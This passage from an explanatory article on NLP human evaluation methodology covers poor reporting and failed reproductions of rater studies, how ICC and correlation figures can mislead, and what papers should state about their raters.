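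Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when ACL venues introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Improvement slowed for both model evaluation and dataset building, so the growing share of model evaluations can't fully explain the slowdown. The audit can't show whether the checklist helped, because nobody knows how reporting would have changed without it. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

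### Attempts to repeat earlier evaluations

Missing details are a particular problem when repeating a study. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for human evaluations to repeat. They began with 177 papers and excluded those that were unsuitable, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have required paying raters more than $2,000. Of the remaining 116, 59 were unclear about how many people took part and 37 about what kind of people they were. Fewer than 5 percent gave enough public information for another team to repeat the work.

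The researchers then wrote to all 116 papers' authors. Forty-five replied, and 20 supplied enough detail for the search to continue. Those who replied but couldn't help had most often left the position they held at the time, usually that of graduate student, and had not kept the files.

The researchers chose six experiments from those 20 papers and found flaws, errors or software bugs in five while preparing to repeat them. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such problems are, since the true share could have been as low as 36 percent even if the six had been a random sample. But the researchers were not looking for bad studies, and they chose from papers whose authors had kept their records and were willing to share them.

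The researchers gave up on exact copies. They standardized each experiment, corrected it where necessary, and asked two laboratories to run it. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) report many of the results. The table shows how often the repeats put pairs of systems in the same order as the original study. Guessing would match the original order for about half of the pairs.

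| What people judged | Raters in each repeat | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |
| Which summary was most and least informative | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Which of two texts was more fluent | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 and 2 of 4 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 and 4 | 12 of 21 and 18 of 21 |
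| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether both raters found errors in a definition | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Scores can change a good deal even when the ranking of the systems doesn't. In the readability study, the two question-writing systems averaged 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5 in the original, but 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. A company that required an average of 4 would have accepted both systems on the original scores and rejected both on the repeat scores.

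Two repeats of the meeting-summary study show how much results can depend on which four people do the rating. In one, the average scores correlated at 0.99 with the original's, or 0.88 when the reference summaries were excluded. In the other, the correlation was 0.01. Either laboratory working alone would have reached a confident but misleading verdict on the original study.

Belz and colleagues pooled the repeats from 2023 to 2025 and found that studies with more raters tended to have more similar scores across repeats. Scores were also more similar when raters compared outputs than when they rated them one at a time, partly because harsh raters can't lower every score in a comparison. The studies also differed in many other ways, so these patterns are weak evidence about what makes an evaluation repeatable.

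The two repeats of the fluency study didn't reproduce its results, even with 90 or more raters each. Their results correlated at 0.75 with each other, but at only −0.36 and 0.07 with the original's. The mismatch seems due less to random error than to some difference between the original study and both repeats, perhaps in the raters or the instructions.

Calculation errors can also make results impossible to repeat. In a study of how well explanations covered a claim, both laboratories recalculated the average ranks from the original raw ratings. Their results differed from the published figures and from each other. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that a software bug can persist even when results reproduce, so a successful repeat doesn't rule out calculation errors.

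### How readers can misread a reliability figure

Suppose a paper reports only "ICC = 0.75", and a team wants to use the same method with three raters per response. The team can expect a reliability of 0.90 if the 0.75 describes one rater, 0.64 if it describes the average of five raters, and only 0.18 if it describes the average of forty. Without knowing which applies, the team might plan a study with too few raters to score single responses reliably.

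A reader can sometimes work out whether a reported ICC describes one rater or the average of all the raters. Many programs print an F statistic, which for the two-way forms is the mean square for items divided by the residual mean square, so ICC(C,k) is 1 − 1 / F. With forty raters, an ICC of 0.75 describes their average if F is 4 and a single rater if F is 121. Without F or the number of raters, the reader can only guess.

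A p-value cannot replace this information. The usual null hypothesis is that the ICC or correlation is zero, and Ji and colleagues call significance in such a test "an extremely low bar". If 40 workers each rate the same 50 responses, a single-rater consistency ICC of 0.02 has a p-value below 0.001. With 1,000 responses, a correlation of 0.09 between two raters has a p-value below 0.01, although one rater's scores explain less than 1 percent of the variance in the other's.

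Ji and colleagues give the example of a 2020 paper by Mehri and Eskenazi on an automatic measure of dialogue quality. Agreement between the expert raters was as low as 0.298 for one of the qualities they rated, but Mehri and Eskenazi marked the correlations between raters as significant at the 0.01 level. A confidence interval would be more useful because it also shows how strong the agreement is likely to be. A correlation of 0.30 over 100 responses has a p-value of about 0.002, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47, so the agreement is probably real but almost certainly not high.

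An average of correlations between pairs of raters can hide large differences between the pairs. Ji and colleagues criticize a dialogue study by Pang and colleagues for reporting a mean correlation of 0.61 without showing how the individual correlations varied. With six raters, all 15 pairs might correlate at 0.61. The mean would also be 0.61 if five raters correlated at about 0.92 with one another and the sixth clicked at random. Clearer instructions might help everyone in the first case, but in the second the problem is one careless worker.

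The method of averaging matters too, because correlations are not additive. A common remedy is to convert them with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, then average the converted values and convert the result back. The average is still 0.61 when all the pairs are equal, but it is 0.78 when one of the six raters clicks at random. Publishing all the correlations, or at least their range, avoids the problem.

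### What a paper should state

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers describe how researchers recruited, trained and paid their raters, and give readers access to the guidelines. A paper that reports the reliability of its ratings should also state:

- The form of the ICC and whether it describes one rater or an average, because the same ratings can give very different values.
- The number of raters per item, including the range if it varies, because readers need it to convert the ICC to the number of raters they plan to use.
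- A 95 percent confidence interval, because it shows how low the reliability could plausibly be.
- The software, its version and the exact function or model, because programs can calculate different forms by default and a fitting procedure can fail without an obvious warning.
- The design, including who rated which items and how the researchers assigned them, because this determines which forms of the ICC are valid and whether one chatbot could have drawn harsher raters.
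- The screening rules, with evidence that the researchers fixed them before seeing any ratings, because a rule chosen afterward can favor the result they hoped for. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose automating as much of an evaluation as is practical to prevent manual mistakes, and a program could also apply the rules to every worker in the same way.
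- The ICC and the chatbots' scores before and after exclusions, because readers need to see how far the ICC and the ranking depend on who was removed.
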